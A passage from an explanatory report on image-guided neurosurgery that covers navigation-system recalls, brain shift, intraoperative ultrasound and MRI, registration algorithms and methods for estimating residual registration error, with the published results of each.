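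Two recalls of the newer StealthStation S8 involved other faults that a landmark check would miss. In the first, which began in September 2023, switching to a different reference scan could move the surgical plan to the wrong place, and switching back did not restore it. The FDA's *Medtronic Navigation Inc. Recalls StealthStation S8 Application Version 2.0 and 2.0.1* reports no injuries. The instrument would still have appeared in the right place, but the target on the screen would have been wrong. The surgeon would have to compare the plan with the anatomy in the scan to notice the error.

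In the second, in 2024, a blank space could replace a digit in the distance to the target or in the number that guides the needle's depth. Fierce Biotech's *FDA boosts Medtronic recall of brain surgery navigation software* gives Medtronic's example, "8_.5 mm", and its statement that users had spotted the problem in all 28 complaints. Surgeons who didn't notice a missing digit would not have complained, so the complaints don't show how often the problem was missed. A gap at the front of a number would be especially easy to overlook, since 12.5 mm would look like 2.5 mm.

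A landmark check can catch the kind of problem Brainlab had. Small errors from separate steps grew when the reference star was far from the site of the operation or when staff moved the camera a long way. For example, if the system misjudges the tilt of the star by half a degree, a point 15 cm away is off by 1.3 mm and a point 45 cm away by 3.9 mm. Brainlab set 45 cm as the maximum distance. It also asked surgeons to check at least one landmark on the far side of the head, further from the star than the site of the operation, where such an error would be largest. The company warned that patients could be seriously injured or die if the user missed the inaccuracy during these checks. It sent the notice in April 2013, almost three years before the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Brainlab Cranial Navigation System* (2016) appeared.

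A landmark check was also the remedy for a 2019 fault in automatic registration with Medtronic's O-arm scanner. According to the FDA (2020), the company told surgeons to verify several known landmarks before navigating.

### Injury reports from sinus surgery

Ear, nose and throat surgeons also use navigation, because the sinuses lie close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) investigated one navigation system, TruDi. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software, which identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

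TruDi had then been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since AI was added, the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

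Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. The reports are not enough to settle the question, because they are unconfirmed and often lack detail, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The comparison of eight with 100 also does not account for how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. If use grew quickly after 2021, reports would have risen even if the system was no more dangerous than before. Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denied this, and both suits were still in progress in February 2026. The same surgeon had operated on both patients, which makes it harder to separate the system's role from other possible causes.

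Brain shift is not a plausible explanation for the misplaced instruments. The sinuses are air-filled spaces in bone, and their walls largely keep their position relative to the rest of the skull, so the rigid-body assumption holds much better in the sinuses than in an open brain.

Three recalls point to other ways TruDi could show an instrument in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a curette (a scraping instrument) whose tip appeared in the wrong place after a software change. RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) covers suction instruments that left the factory with the wrong calibration. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025) covers certain combinations of instrument adapter and patient tracker that may not meet the specified accuracy. None of the recalls lists AI as the reason, and none establishes what happened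 to the injured patients.

Touching a bony landmark with the affected instrument would reveal such an error if it was large enough to see. A surgeon who checked with a correctly calibrated pointer instead would find a good match, and could then pick up the curette and rely on a display that showed its tip in the wrong place.

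## Taking a new picture during the operation

To find out where tissue beyond the pointer's reach has gone, the surgical team needs a new image of the brain, usually from ultrasound or MRI. With ultrasound, the computer keeps the old MRI and moves it to fit the new image. With intraoperative MRI, a new scan replaces the old one. (Some hospitals use CT, but Assis and colleagues note that it exposes the patient to radiation and shows soft tissue with limited contrast.)

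### Matching ultrasound to the earlier MRI

An ultrasound probe sends sound into the tissue and builds an image from the echoes. Staff attach reflective markers to the probe so that the camera can track it like a pointer. An earlier calibration measures where the image lies relative to those markers, so the computer can work out where every dot in the image is in the room. As the surgeon sweeps the probe over the brain, the computer combines the image slices into a three-dimensional volume.

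The computer first lays this volume over the MRI using the registration from the start of the operation. This step doesn't correct anything, but it can reveal a mismatch deep in the brain. *Brainshift correction using navigated intraoperative ultrasound informs intraoperative decision-making during glioma surgery* (Rai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) recommends making the ultrasound partly transparent and comparing structures that appear in both images, such as the ventricle walls and the falx (the stiff membrane between the two halves of the brain). If the falx appears in two places, either the registration is wrong or the brain has moved.

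To correct the mismatch by rigid image fusion, the computer searches for a further rotation and translation that align the contents of the two images, then applies them to the MRI. Like the original registration, this method adjusts six numbers, but it gets them from the brain instead of from markers on the head.

The computer can't simply subtract one image from the other and look for the smallest difference, because brightness represents different things in each. As Gerard and colleagues explain, ultrasound is bright where sound crosses between tissues that carry it differently. The grooves of the brain's surface, the falx and the walls of blood vessels therefore look bright, while the fluid-filled ventricles look dark. The same tissue can also look brighter or darker when the surgeon tilts the probe.

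One way around this is a measure called the linear correlation of linear combination. For each small patch of the image, the computer tests how well it can reproduce the ultrasound brightness U from the MRI brightness M and the strength of the MRI's edges, |∇M|:

U ≈ α M + β |∇M| + γ

The method calculates new values of α, β and γ for every patch, then searches for the position of the MRI at which the formula fits best overall. A bright boundary on ultrasound can then match an edge in the MRI, even if the tissue on both sides is dark.

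Other programs match only certain structures. In *Intra-operative correction of brain-shift*, Reinertsen, Lindseth and colleagues (2014) matched blood vessels extracted from an MRI scan made before surgery with those extracted from a type of ultrasound that detects flowing blood. They ran the method inside the navigation software to correct brain shift during operations.

### Replacing the scan with a new MRI

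For an intraoperative MRI, the surgeon stops, closes the wound temporarily, and waits while staff move the patient into the scanner or bring the scanner to the patient. The team then registers the new scan, and the surgeon continues using it. The new scan shows where the tissue now lies, so nobody has to work out how it moved. Bayer and colleagues conclude that this seems to be the most reliable way to compensate for brain shift. Ordinary registration error remains, and maps of brain function or nerve fibers made before the operation stay out of date unless the team repeats them or adjusts them to fit the new scan.

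The main drawback is that a session with a modern scanner can take an hour or more, including preparation. Assis and colleagues report that teams usually take only one scan, near the end of the planned resection, to look for leftover tumor. By then, the surgeon has done most of the cutting guided by the old scan. An ultrasound volume takes about five minutes, according to Bayer and colleagues. Fayez, Abougamil and colleagues (2026), in *Navigated Intraoperative Ultrasound in Functionally Eloquent Tumour Resection*, add that surgeons can repeat the ultrasound throughout an operation without redesigning the operating room.

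| | Tracked ultrasound | Intraoperative MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low; the equipment is portable | High; the room and the instruments must suit the magnet |
| Delay for each image | About 5 minutes | Often an hour or more |
| Image quality | Variable; depends on the operator and takes experience to read | High for soft tissue, especially with a strong magnet |
| Availability | Wide | 43 centers in the United States and 25 elsewhere in 2018 |
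| Updates in one operation | As many as the surgeon wants | Usually one |

Hospitals that choose MRI must also decide how strong a magnet to buy. Veeva's trial registration *iMRI guided resection in cerebral glioma surgery* contrasts scanners of 0.5 tesla (T) or less with those of 1.5 T or more. Stronger scanners give better images and more types of image, but they cost more and need more equipment. Some weaker scanners have an open design that lets surgeons operate inside the magnet, which makes repeated scans such as those by Nabavi and colleagues much easier.

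Ultrasound images tend to get worse as the operation goes on. Fluid in the cavity barely weakens the sound, so the tissue behind it can look unnaturally bright, and the surgeon may mistake the brightness for leftover tumor. A large cavity can also prevent good contact between the probe and the brain.

### How much of the error ultrasound removes

To measure the effect of a correction, researchers mark the same landmarks in both images and calculate the distance between each pair before and after the correction. The results below are averages, and most come from the review by Gerard and colleagues, which includes a study by the same team. Iversen and colleagues tested a fully automatic system during 13 operations.

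| Study | Patients | Stage of surgery | Error before correction (mm) | Error after correction (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riva and colleagues | 8 | Before opening the dura | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Riva and colleagues | 8 | After opening the dura | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Riva and colleagues | 8 | After resection | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Iversen and colleagues | 13 | Before resection | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Gerard and colleagues | 8 | Before resection | 6.2 | 2.4 |
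| Xiao and colleagues | 5 | Before resection | 7.2 | 1.7 |

Xiao and colleagues had the lowest error, but they did the matching after the operations and let the image deform, so their figure doesn't show what a surgeon would get from rigid fusion in the operating room. Iversen's study is more realistic, and its surgeons judged the corrected display accurate enough to guide the resection in only 9 of the 13 cases. The correction reduced the median error from 5.1 to 2.7 mm, but the average after correction was 4.5 mm, which suggests that a few much larger errors remained.

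The three rows for Riva and colleagues are the most informative because they follow the same patients through the operation. The team matched the first ultrasound volume to the MRI, then matched the later volumes to the first one and applied the result to the MRI. Matching ultrasound to ultrasound is easier than matching it to MRI. Rigid correction removed 54 percent of the error before the surgeons opened the dura, 32 percent afterward, and 11 percent after the resection, when the mismatch was greatest. The last improvement was not statistically significant.

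Eight patients is a small sample, but a larger set of scans shows a similar pattern. Canalini and colleagues, whose work Gerard and colleagues also review, matched ultrasound volumes from a public collection. Before matching, the error was about 3.5 mm in both the earlier scans and those taken after resection. The better of their two methods reduced it to 1.4 mm in the earlier scans but only to 2.1 mm in those taken after resection. The starting errors were almost equal, so they can't explain the difference.

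The kind of mismatch is a better explanation. Before the surgeon opens the dura, much of the error probably comes from registration and equipment, which misplace the whole brain together, so a single rotation and translation can correct it. Once the dura is open, the surface may sink while the midline stays almost still, so no single movement of the scan can align with both.

Resection makes this worse. Suppose the two walls of a cavity each move 6 mm inward. If the computer moves the MRI 6 mm to fit one wall, the other wall is 12 mm off. The best compromise is to leave the MRI where it is, with an error of 6 mm at each wall. Rotation doesn't help, because the walls are now closer together and a rigid movement cannot change the distance between two points.

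A deformable match, which lets each part of the image move by a different amount, could bring both walls into place, but it cannot deal with missing tissue. The old MRI shows a tumor where the ultrasound shows a hole, and no movement of tissue turns one into the other. A program that assumes every point has a counterpart may drag the wall of the cavity to the old edge of the tumor, or stretch healthy brain to fill the gap. Riva and colleagues also tried deformable matching and found no significant improvement after resection. Assis and colleagues describe newer methods, many of them using machine learning, that are designed to handle missing counterparts.

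The true errors may be larger than the measured ones. Researchers can place a landmark only on a structure visible in both images, so they cannot measure the error where a structure is missing from one of them.

Developers face a similar limit when they recalibrate an AI model. A common method replaces each predicted risk p with a new risk q:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b log(p / (1 − p))

The developers choose a and b to fit recent patients. Like rigid fusion, recalibration uses a few numbers to move everything together, and it works well if risk has changed in much the same way for everyone. It could correct the average prediction of the cardiovascular model that predates statins. But if the model has no information about who takes statins, the new predictions will be too high for many patients who take them and too low for many who don't. Recalibration also can't supply the missing input if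 a hospital stops doing a blood test that the model relies on, much as the old MRI has nothing to match in the cavity.

### A nerve pathway in the wrong place

Rai and colleagues at the Tata Memorial Centre in Mumbai describe a case in which a correction mattered for a surgical decision. A 31-year-old woman had weakness on her right side and repeated seizures. Her tumor touched the part of the brain that controls movement and reached back to the corticospinal tract, the bundle of nerve fibers that carries movement commands toward the spinal cord. The surgeons wanted to remove as much tumor as possible while leaving a margin beside the tract. An MRI taken before the operation showed where the tract ran.

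The surgeons took ultrasound volumes before opening the dura, after opening it, and after finishing the resection. The first volume already showed a mismatch, which they corrected with rigid fusion. The correction still held after they opened the dura, so they left it alone. After the resection, the mismatch had returned, and the display showed the tract running through the middle of the cavity. When they applied rigid fusion again, the displayed tract moved to the cavity's edge. Electrical stimulation there produced muscle responses, which agreed with the corrected image. An MRI after the operation showed the tract intact.

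The uncorrected image showed the tract in the middle of the cavity, so a surgeon might have thought the tissue at the edge lay beyond the tract and seen no reason to spare it, whereas the corrected image gave a reason to stop. Rai and colleagues present the correction as informing their decisions, but they do not describe a change of plan, and the stimulation would probably have warned them without the corrected image.

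The correction worked here after a resection, although Riva and colleagues found little benefit on average at that stage. Rai and colleagues warn that it may not always be adequate after a resection, because the brain has usually deformed by then. They could confirm that it worked in this case because stimulation tests the living tissue and does not depend on any image.

### When to take the next image

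Even a perfect correction is accurate only at the moment of the scan, because the new image starts to go out of date as soon as the surgeon resumes operating.

Surgical teams take new images at set points in the operation. In the workflow that Assis and colleagues describe, surgeons use ultrasound before opening the dura to confirm that they can reach the tumor, and again afterward to find its margins and check for brain shift. They scan again periodically during the resection to look for leftover tumor. This schedule makes more sense than scanning at fixed time intervals because it follows the events likely to move the brain.

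At each point, the Mumbai team first checked the match and corrected it only if necessary. Leaving a good match alone makes sense because correcting it interrupts the surgery and an automatic match can fail. A software agent that edits shared documents could similarly check for a newer version just before each edit, when an old copy would do harm, and reload the document only if someone had changed it.

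Gerard and colleagues point out that nobody has established how often surgeons need an update, or at which stages it matters most. Once the cavity is open, a surgeon can see much of the surrounding anatomy directly. They even ask whether surgeons should stop updating the MRI and learn to work from live ultrasound, which always shows the brain's current state.

The best evidence against that idea comes from a study by Liang and colleagues in the same review. They looked back at 45 patients who had all had ultrasound during surgery. Surgeons removed the whole visible tumor in 22 of 26 patients when the system matched the ultrasound to the MRI, but in only 6 of 19 when they used ultrasound alone. Patients in the matched group also had fewer complications. Liang and colleagues thought the main reason was that surgeons found MRI clearer and more comfortable to work from. However, the patients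 were not randomly assigned to the two methods, so differences between the patients or their surgeons may account for part of the gap.

### Whether patients benefit

The strongest evidence on intraoperative MRI comes from a randomized trial in Frankfurt, *Intraoperative MRI guidance and extent of resection in glioma surgery* (Senft and colleagues, 2011). The trial enrolled 58 adults whose gliomas, a common type of brain tumor, looked completely removable on scans. It assigned half to surgery guided by intraoperative MRI and half to conventional surgery under a microscope. Among the 49 patients analyzed, surgeons removed all the visible tumor in 23 of 24 (96 percent) with MRI and 17 of 25 (68 percent) without it. The surgeons knew which method they were using, but the radiologist who judged the scans did not.

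Three patients in the trial's MRI group (13 percent) and two in the control group (8 percent) had new neurological problems after surgery. These numbers are too small to show whether MRI made the surgery somewhat safer or somewhat more dangerous. Reassuringly, none of the patients whose surgeons removed more tumor because of the scan got worse.

Tumors also seemed to grow back later in the patients scanned during surgery. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *MR guidance improves outcome after brain surgery* (2011), the disease had progressed within six months in almost twice as many patients in the conventional group as in the MRI group. Progression is closer to what matters to patients than the appearance of a scan, but it does not measure survival. Wiki Journal Club's *Intraoperative MRI-Guided Resection in Cerebral Glioma Surgery* concludes that, as of 2015, studies had not conclusively shown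 that intraoperative MRI helped patients live longer. It also notes that the Frankfurt trial covered only tumors away from critical areas of the brain. A stronger scanner might do better than the one used in the trial, a mobile 0.15 T device according to the team's conference abstract, *A prospective randomized trial on intraoperative MRI-guided vs. conventional microsurgical resection* (2011).

Many surgeons expect more complete removal to lengthen life. *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* (Harper, Perryman and colleagues, 2026) calls the extent of removal one of the strongest predictors of survival that surgeons can influence in glioblastoma, the most aggressive of the common brain cancers. But much of the evidence is observational. Surgeons can remove more of a tumor that is small and easy to reach, and patients with such tumors might live longer anyway. Glioblastoma cells also spread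 well beyond the edge visible on MRI, so some remain even after a "complete" resection. Raising the rate of complete removal from 68 to 96 percent therefore need not produce a similar gain in survival.

A second randomized trial of intraoperative MRI did little to settle the question. In *Intraoperative magnetic resonance imaging versus standard neuronavigation*, Kubben, Scholtes and colleagues presented an interim analysis of 14 adults, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

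Gerard and colleagues review two retrospective studies that compared surgery with and without ultrasound. Petridis and colleagues found that surgeons located the tumor in all 15 operations with ultrasound but missed it in 5 of 19 without it. If ultrasound made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still arise about 5 times in 100. Steno and colleagues studied 49 patients who were awake during surgery for slow-growing tumors near brain areas responsible for important functions. Surgeons removed an average of 87 percent of the tumor with ultrasound and 76 percent with navigation alone, and the comparison detected no increase in lasting or temporary problems.

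Neither result isolates the benefit of correcting brain shift. A new image also shows leftover tumor directly, so surgeons might remove more of it even if the navigation system never used the image to update the old scan. The same applies to the Frankfurt trial.

In some operations, a better image may not lead surgeons to remove more tumor. When a tumor is in or near an area that controls important functions, surgeons often have to stop because going further would damage those functions, even if they can see the remaining tumor clearly. Fayez and colleagues report on 104 such patients in London. Of the 49 who had no weakness before surgery and whose later condition was recorded, ten developed a new problem with movement. All 104 patients had ultrasound, so the series can't show whether it helped. The hospital also didn't record how often the images changed what the surgeons did.

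Trials differ in how closely their outcomes reflect what patients care about. In *Intraoperative B-Mode Ultrasound Guided Surgery and the Extent of Glioblastoma Resection*, a Rotterdam trial of 50 patients, the main outcome was complete removal of the visible tumor. The trial that Veeva describes, which used a 3.0 T scanner, was also designed to measure how long patients lived without the disease progressing. DecenTrialz's *iMRI guided resection in cerebral glioma surgery* lists 321 patients for this trial, more than five times as many as in the Frankfurt trial.

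The British trial FUTURE-GB goes further by measuring deterioration-free survival, so a patient who lives longer but loses function early does not count as a success. *Functional and Ultrasound Guided Resection of Glioblastoma* gives the trial's target as 357 patients. All of them have standard surgery, with navigation and a drug that makes tumor tissue glow. Half also have ultrasound and diffusion tensor imaging, a type of MRI that maps nerve fibers. If these patients do better, the trial will not show which of the two additions was responsible. Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at ultrasound and diffusion tensor imaging during surgery* reports that recruitment ended in April 2025, and the results are still to come.

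## Calculating the movement and estimating the remaining error

An ultrasound probe images only the tissue in front of it, and a camera above the wound records only the exposed surface. To correct the scan everywhere else, a computer has to calculate how the rest of the brain moved. Some programs use the physics of soft tissue, and others use patterns learned from earlier patients. Both produce a complete picture that includes regions nobody has imaged since the operation began, so the surgeon also needs to know how wrong it might be at each point.

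### Treating the brain as an elastic solid

A biomechanical model calculates how soft tissue deforms under force. Researchers outline the brain, skull, ventricles and tumor on the preoperative MRI and fill these shapes with a mesh of small blocks that meet at points called nodes. They assign a stiffness to each type of tissue and set boundary conditions, which are rules for the edges of the model. For example, the brainstem might stay fixed while the surface of the brain can press against the skull or pull away from it. Researchers include gravity and the loss of fluid as forces.

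In the simplest version, these choices give a large set of linear equations:

K u = f

Here u lists the displacement of every node, f lists the forces, and K describes how strongly the mesh resists each movement. The computer solves for u, estimates the displacement of points between nodes, and shifts every point of the old MRI by its displacement.

Forces alone predict brain shift poorly because it varies so much between patients. Dartmouth's *Estimation of Intraoperative Brain Deformation* therefore describes a model that also uses measurements from the operation. Ultrasound volumes taken before and after the dura is opened show how far features inside the brain have moved, and a pair of cameras records the shape of the exposed surface. These measurements are sparse, meaning they cover only a small part of the brain. The computer finds a deformation that agrees with them and uses the physics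 to estimate the movement elsewhere.

Measuring how far the tissue has moved can make the calculation less dependent on its stiffness. In a simple example, a column of tissue 60 mm deep is fixed at the bottom, and its top has sunk by a measured 6 mm. If the stiffness is the same throughout and no other force acts on the column, its midpoint has sunk by 3 mm. Doubling the stiffness everywhere doesn't change this result, because the measurement already fixes the total movement. If the model predicted the sinking from gravity alone, doubling the stiffness would halve every displacement.

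The measurement doesn't remove the need for assumptions, however. If the lower half of the column is twice as stiff as the upper half, the upper half shortens by 4 mm and the lower half by only 2 mm, so the midpoint sinks by 2 mm. A model that assumed uniform stiffness would match the surface exactly and still be 1 mm off at the midpoint.

The Dartmouth group illustrates its method with a 56-year-old man who had surgery for a malignant glioma. The team took ultrasound and camera images at five stages and produced an updated MRI for each stage after the dura was open. Features in the updated scans lined up with the ultrasound and the camera surfaces. This agreement is encouraging, but like the FRE, it partly measures how well the model fits its own data, because the model uses the same kinds of images as input. The group suggests also checking the result with fluorescence, which makes tumor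 tissue glow, once the tumor is in view.

Biomechanical models remain mostly research tools. Assis and colleagues attribute this to heavy computation, sensitivity to errors in the mesh, and the difficulty of measuring stiffness in a living patient.

A neural network can replace much of the computation. Muniya, Kronreif and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning based Non-Rigid Volume-to-Surface Registration for Brain Shift compensation*, trained one to infer movement throughout the brain from a partly visible surface. They artificially deformed preoperative scans from ReMIND, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and gave the network only a patch of each deformed surface. Its average error was 1.13 mm. This figure measures how well the network reproduces the researchers' simulations, which supplied both the surfaces and the correct answers, and real brains may deform differently.

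### Learning to match two images

If the team has a new image of the brain's interior, a program can instead find the displacements that make the old scan match it. Let F be the new image, M the old scan, and u(x) the displacement at point x. The program looks for the u that makes this sum as small as possible:

Difference between F(x) and M(x + u(x)) + λ × roughness of u

The first part measures how badly the images match. The second is large when neighboring points move very differently, which rarely happens in healthy tissue. Without the second part, the program could improve the match by scrambling the scan. The number λ sets the balance between them.

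Older, iterative methods start with a rough guess for one patient and adjust u until the sum stops falling, which often takes several minutes. In learned registration, developers use the same sum to train a neural network on many pairs of images. They don't need the true displacements, because they can measure the match from the images, though some developers do train on known displacements, usually simulated ones or the output of an older program. After training, the network predicts a displacement for every point of a new patient's scan in seconds or less.

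DIRAC, one of the networks that Assis and colleagues review, handles removed tissue by matching the images in both directions. A point carried from the old scan to the new one and back should return to its starting place. If it doesn't, DIRAC treats the tissue there as missing or altered and leaves that region out of the comparison.

An iterative program solves each case from that patient's own images, with a few settings that its developers chose in advance. A network is faster, but its result also depends on the patients in its training data. It can therefore correct outdated input while introducing errors from outdated training data.

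### Accuracy depends on the test

Assis and colleagues reviewed 41 studies published between January 2020 and April 2025, 30 of which used deep learning. The table gives the lowest errors they report for the four main public collections.

| Collection | Source | Patients | Images to match | Best reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESECT | Trondheim | 23 | MRI and ultrasound, before resection | Under 1 to 2 mm |
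| BITE | Montreal | 14 | MRI and ultrasound, before resection | 1 to 2 mm |
| ReMIND | Boston | 114 | MRI and ultrasound, after resection | 3 to 5 mm |
| BraTS-Reg | Several institutions | 259 | MRI before surgery and at follow-up | 1 to 3 mm |

The target error for many navigation systems is 2 to 3 mm. The best methods reach that range before resection but often exceed it afterward.

Older methods are still strong when the images come from different types of scanner. In a 2024 contest, teams had to match preoperative MRI to ultrasound taken after resection. The initial average error was 4.81 mm. NiftyReg, an iterative program the organizers included only for comparison, reduced it to 2.87 mm and beat every entry. The three leading teams had errors of 3.63 to 4.42 mm. At the landmarks with the largest initial errors, NiftyReg still left an average error of 4.54 mm. The test set had only ten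 pairs of scans, so the exact ranking could easily change with more patients.

Networks do better when both images are MRI scans. In the BraTS-Reg contest, DIRAC reduced the median error from 3.59 to 1.60 mm, compared with 1.78 mm for an established iterative program. Several other leading entries refined a network's prediction for each patient with an iterative method. *A Systematic Benchmark of Intraoperative Ultrasound-to-MR Synthesis for Brain Tumour Surgery* (Esteban-Sinovas, Cepeda and colleagues, 2026) reports that such hybrids were also the strongest learned entries in the 2024 and 2025 contests for MRI and ultrasound. The refinement makes sense because it fits the result to the patient being operated on, whatever the training data contained.

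The patients in these tests usually come from the same collection as the training data, and tests on data from other hospitals are rare. This is a serious gap because equipment differs so much between hospitals. Trondheim used a flat ultrasound probe, Boston a curved one, and Montreal a third type with a lower frequency range. Esteban-Sinovas and colleagues conclude that learned registration carries over to new hospitals less reliably than iterative methods do.

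### Predicting the shift before surgery

In *From Pre- to Intra-operative MRI*, Peng, Fiore and colleagues (2026) tried to predict brain shift using only the preoperative MRI and the side of the planned surgery. They trained and tested their network, NeuralShift, on 98 patients at one London hospital who had part of a temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. This operation is a good starting point because surgeons perform it in much the same way each time. Each patient had an MRI after the resection, which the team used to calculate how the brain had moved.

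The network's prediction of the brain's outline overlapped with the real one by 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, but the uncorrected old scan already scored 0.92. Errors at anatomical landmarks were as low as 1.12 mm in the best result. The researchers took the landmarks' "true" positions from NiftyReg, which had also supplied the displacements for training, instead of locating them directly in the later MRI. If NiftyReg misplaced a landmark, the network could repeat the mistake and still score well.

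A prediction like this could help a surgeon plan an operation, but it is a weak basis for navigation. It would be the same whether the brain sank, bulged or hardly moved that day, and Nabavi and colleagues saw all three. NeuralShift also predicts the brain's state at one late stage, so its prediction could be wrong earlier in the operation even if it is accurate at that stage.

### A new MRI made from ultrasound

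Shifting or warping the old MRI cannot make it show the new cavity, so *What Neurosurgeons Need to See* (Cepeda, Esteban-Sinovas and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to turn an ultrasound volume into a synthetic MRI. The surgeon sees this synthetic image inside the cone that the ultrasound covers and the preoperative MRI outside it. The two images blend over several millimeters, which avoids a hard edge but leaves the boundary faintly visible. The researchers want surgeons to see the boundary because it marks which part of the picture is up to date.

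They tested the method on 14 patients with 215 pairs of landmarks. The average error fell from 6.27 mm to 5.86 mm, nearly the same as the 5.85 mm that NiftyReg achieved without a synthetic image. The researchers say their contribution is the synthetic image, not a gain in registration accuracy. The process took about eight and a half minutes per patient, whereas Assis and colleagues consider under a minute practical during surgery.

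NiftyReg's error here was twice the 2.87 mm it had in the 2024 contest, although both tests used scans from the same Boston collection. Cepeda and colleagues point out that the contest organizers had already roughly aligned the images, while their own test started from the raw scans. They also chose landmarks near the cavity and the edge of the tumor, where matching is hardest. An error measured under easy conditions may therefore be a poor guide for a surgeon to the error in a difficult operation.

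A synthetic MRI also makes it harder to tell old information from new. With an ordinary preoperative scan, the surgeon knows that the whole picture is old. In the synthetic version, one part reflects a recent ultrasound, another is an old image that the computer may have moved, and both look like MRI. Even inside the ultrasound cone, some areas may contain little information, such as the acoustic shadow behind bone, but the network still fills them with something that resembles brain. Biomechanical models have a milder form of the problem, because an updated scan looks equally sharp where the team measured the movement and where the computer inferred it.

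A realistic synthetic image may not be useful. Esteban-Sinovas and colleagues ran 48 experiments with different networks and settings, and tested whether a separate program could find the tumor or cavity in the synthetic images. The program tended to do worse on images that scored higher on a common measure of structural similarity to the real MRI, with a correlation of −0.64. A measure closer to human visual perception was a better indicator of how well the program would do.

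Cepeda and colleagues added a confidence map to warn surgeons about unreliable areas. The computer rotates and flips the ultrasound in eight ways, makes a synthetic MRI from each version, and returns the results to the original orientation. The display turns red where the eight images differ. The correlation between these differences and the true error was only 0.20. The researchers acknowledge that the map cannot detect a plausible but invented feature that appears in all eight images.

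The team made a second map that flags dark areas, where there is little or no ultrasound signal. It caught 96 percent of them, but only about a third of what it flagged was dark. The team left the map off the surgeon's display because it did not predict the measured error. However, the MRI used for the comparison was also nearly black in many of those areas, which made the error look smaller than it was. There is a good case for showing the map anyway, perhaps with fewer false warnings, because a surgeon should know when part of an image is not based on a measurement.

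### Programs that estimate their own misalignment

A more direct approach is to train a program to estimate the remaining error, meaning how many millimeters apart matching structures in the old MRI and the new ultrasound still are after registration. The program needs training examples with known errors, which real operations rarely provide. In *Estimating the registration error of brain MRI data based on regression U-Net*, Nascimento, François and colleagues say the problem remains difficult because this ground truth is lacking. Researchers therefore usually create the errors themselves.

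In *A Review of Estimating Image Registration Error and Confidence*, Bierbrier (2022) generated artificial ultrasound images from the MRI scans of twelve patients. Each artificial image matched its MRI exactly, so when Bierbrier deformed it by up to 15 mm, the error at every point was known. A neural network learned to estimate the error at each point by comparing small blocks of the two images, producing an error map. On two patients kept out of training, the estimates were off by 0.85 mm on average and had a correlation of 0.84 with the true errors. Salari, Rasoulian and colleagues (2023) note in *FocalErrorNet* that a further version, which Bierbrier and colleagues published in 2023, performed well on simulated images but less well on real ones.

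FocalErrorNet uses real ultrasound from 22 patients in the Trondheim collection. The team aligned each ultrasound volume with the MRI at landmarks that experts had marked in both. They then deformed each volume ten times, moving its control points by random distances of up to 30 mm. They cut 3,380 pairs of cubes from the results, with each cube 16.5 mm wide and centered on a landmark. The network estimates one average error for each cube, so it does not produce a detailed map.

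The method also estimates its own uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout. The computer analyzes the same cube 200 times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time. The average of the 200 answers is the estimated error, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. If the average is 4 mm and the standard deviation is 1 mm, the surgeon learns that the images are probably misaligned, but that the size of the misalignment is unclear.

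Salari and colleagues compared FocalErrorNet with the type of network Bierbrier used, trained on the same data. The last row shows the results when they moved the test cubes up to 5 mm away from the landmarks.

| Test | Measure | FocalErrorNet | Earlier type of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes centered on landmarks | Average mistake in the estimate | 0.59 mm | 1.69 mm |
| Cubes centered on landmarks | Correlation with the true error | 0.82 | 0.61 |
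| Cubes up to 5 mm from landmarks | Average mistake in the estimate | 1.28 mm | 2.49 mm |
| Cubes up to 5 mm from landmarks | Correlation with the true error | 0.41 | 0.20 |

FocalErrorNet's uncertainty was useful on the cubes centered on landmarks, where it had a correlation of 0.70 with the size of the network's mistakes. But moving the cubes a few millimeters halved the correlation between estimated and true error, so the estimates accounted for about 67 percent of the variation in error at the landmarks and 17 percent nearby. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to a lack of visible features in the ultrasound. Surgeons cannot operate only where the features are clear, so the result away from the landmarks is probably closer to what they would get.

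*Dense Error Map Estimation for MRI-Ultrasound Registration in Brain Tumor Surgery* (Salari, Rasoulian and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper by the same team, describes a network that estimates the error at every point in a cube 32 mm wide. Its estimates were off by 0.5 mm on average, and each took 1.77 seconds, which is fast enough for surgery. These results do not prove that it is more accurate than FocalErrorNet, because the artificial displacements went up to only 10 mm, compared with 30 mm for FocalErrorNet.

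The known errors in both studies are less certain than they appear. After the initial alignment, the landmarks in the two images were less than a thousandth of a millimeter apart on average, but this only shows that the computer fitted the landmarks it was given. According to Cepeda and colleagues, experts marking such landmarks in three-dimensional ultrasound differ by about 1.9 mm. The supposedly perfect starting alignment could therefore be wrong by more than the half millimeter that separates the estimates from the "truth."

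Other researchers estimate uncertainty as part of the registration itself. PULPo, another method in the review by Assis and colleagues, predicts a range of possible displacements at each point, for both broad and local movements. The surgeon could then see when several deformations fit the images almost equally well.

A map like this is useful only if its uncertain areas are the places where the registration is wrong. *Recursive Uncertainty-Gated Image Registration for Learning-based Algorithms* (2026) sets out a test that compares the 20 percent of pixels with the highest predicted uncertainty to the 20 percent with the largest remaining mismatch. If the map were unrelated to the errors, about a fifth of the pixels in one group would also be in the other by chance, so the overlap must be clearly higher than that. However, the test measures mismatch as a difference in brightness. Different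 pieces of tissue can be equally bright, so the test could miss some of the errors that matter in surgery.

### Putting the estimate on the screen

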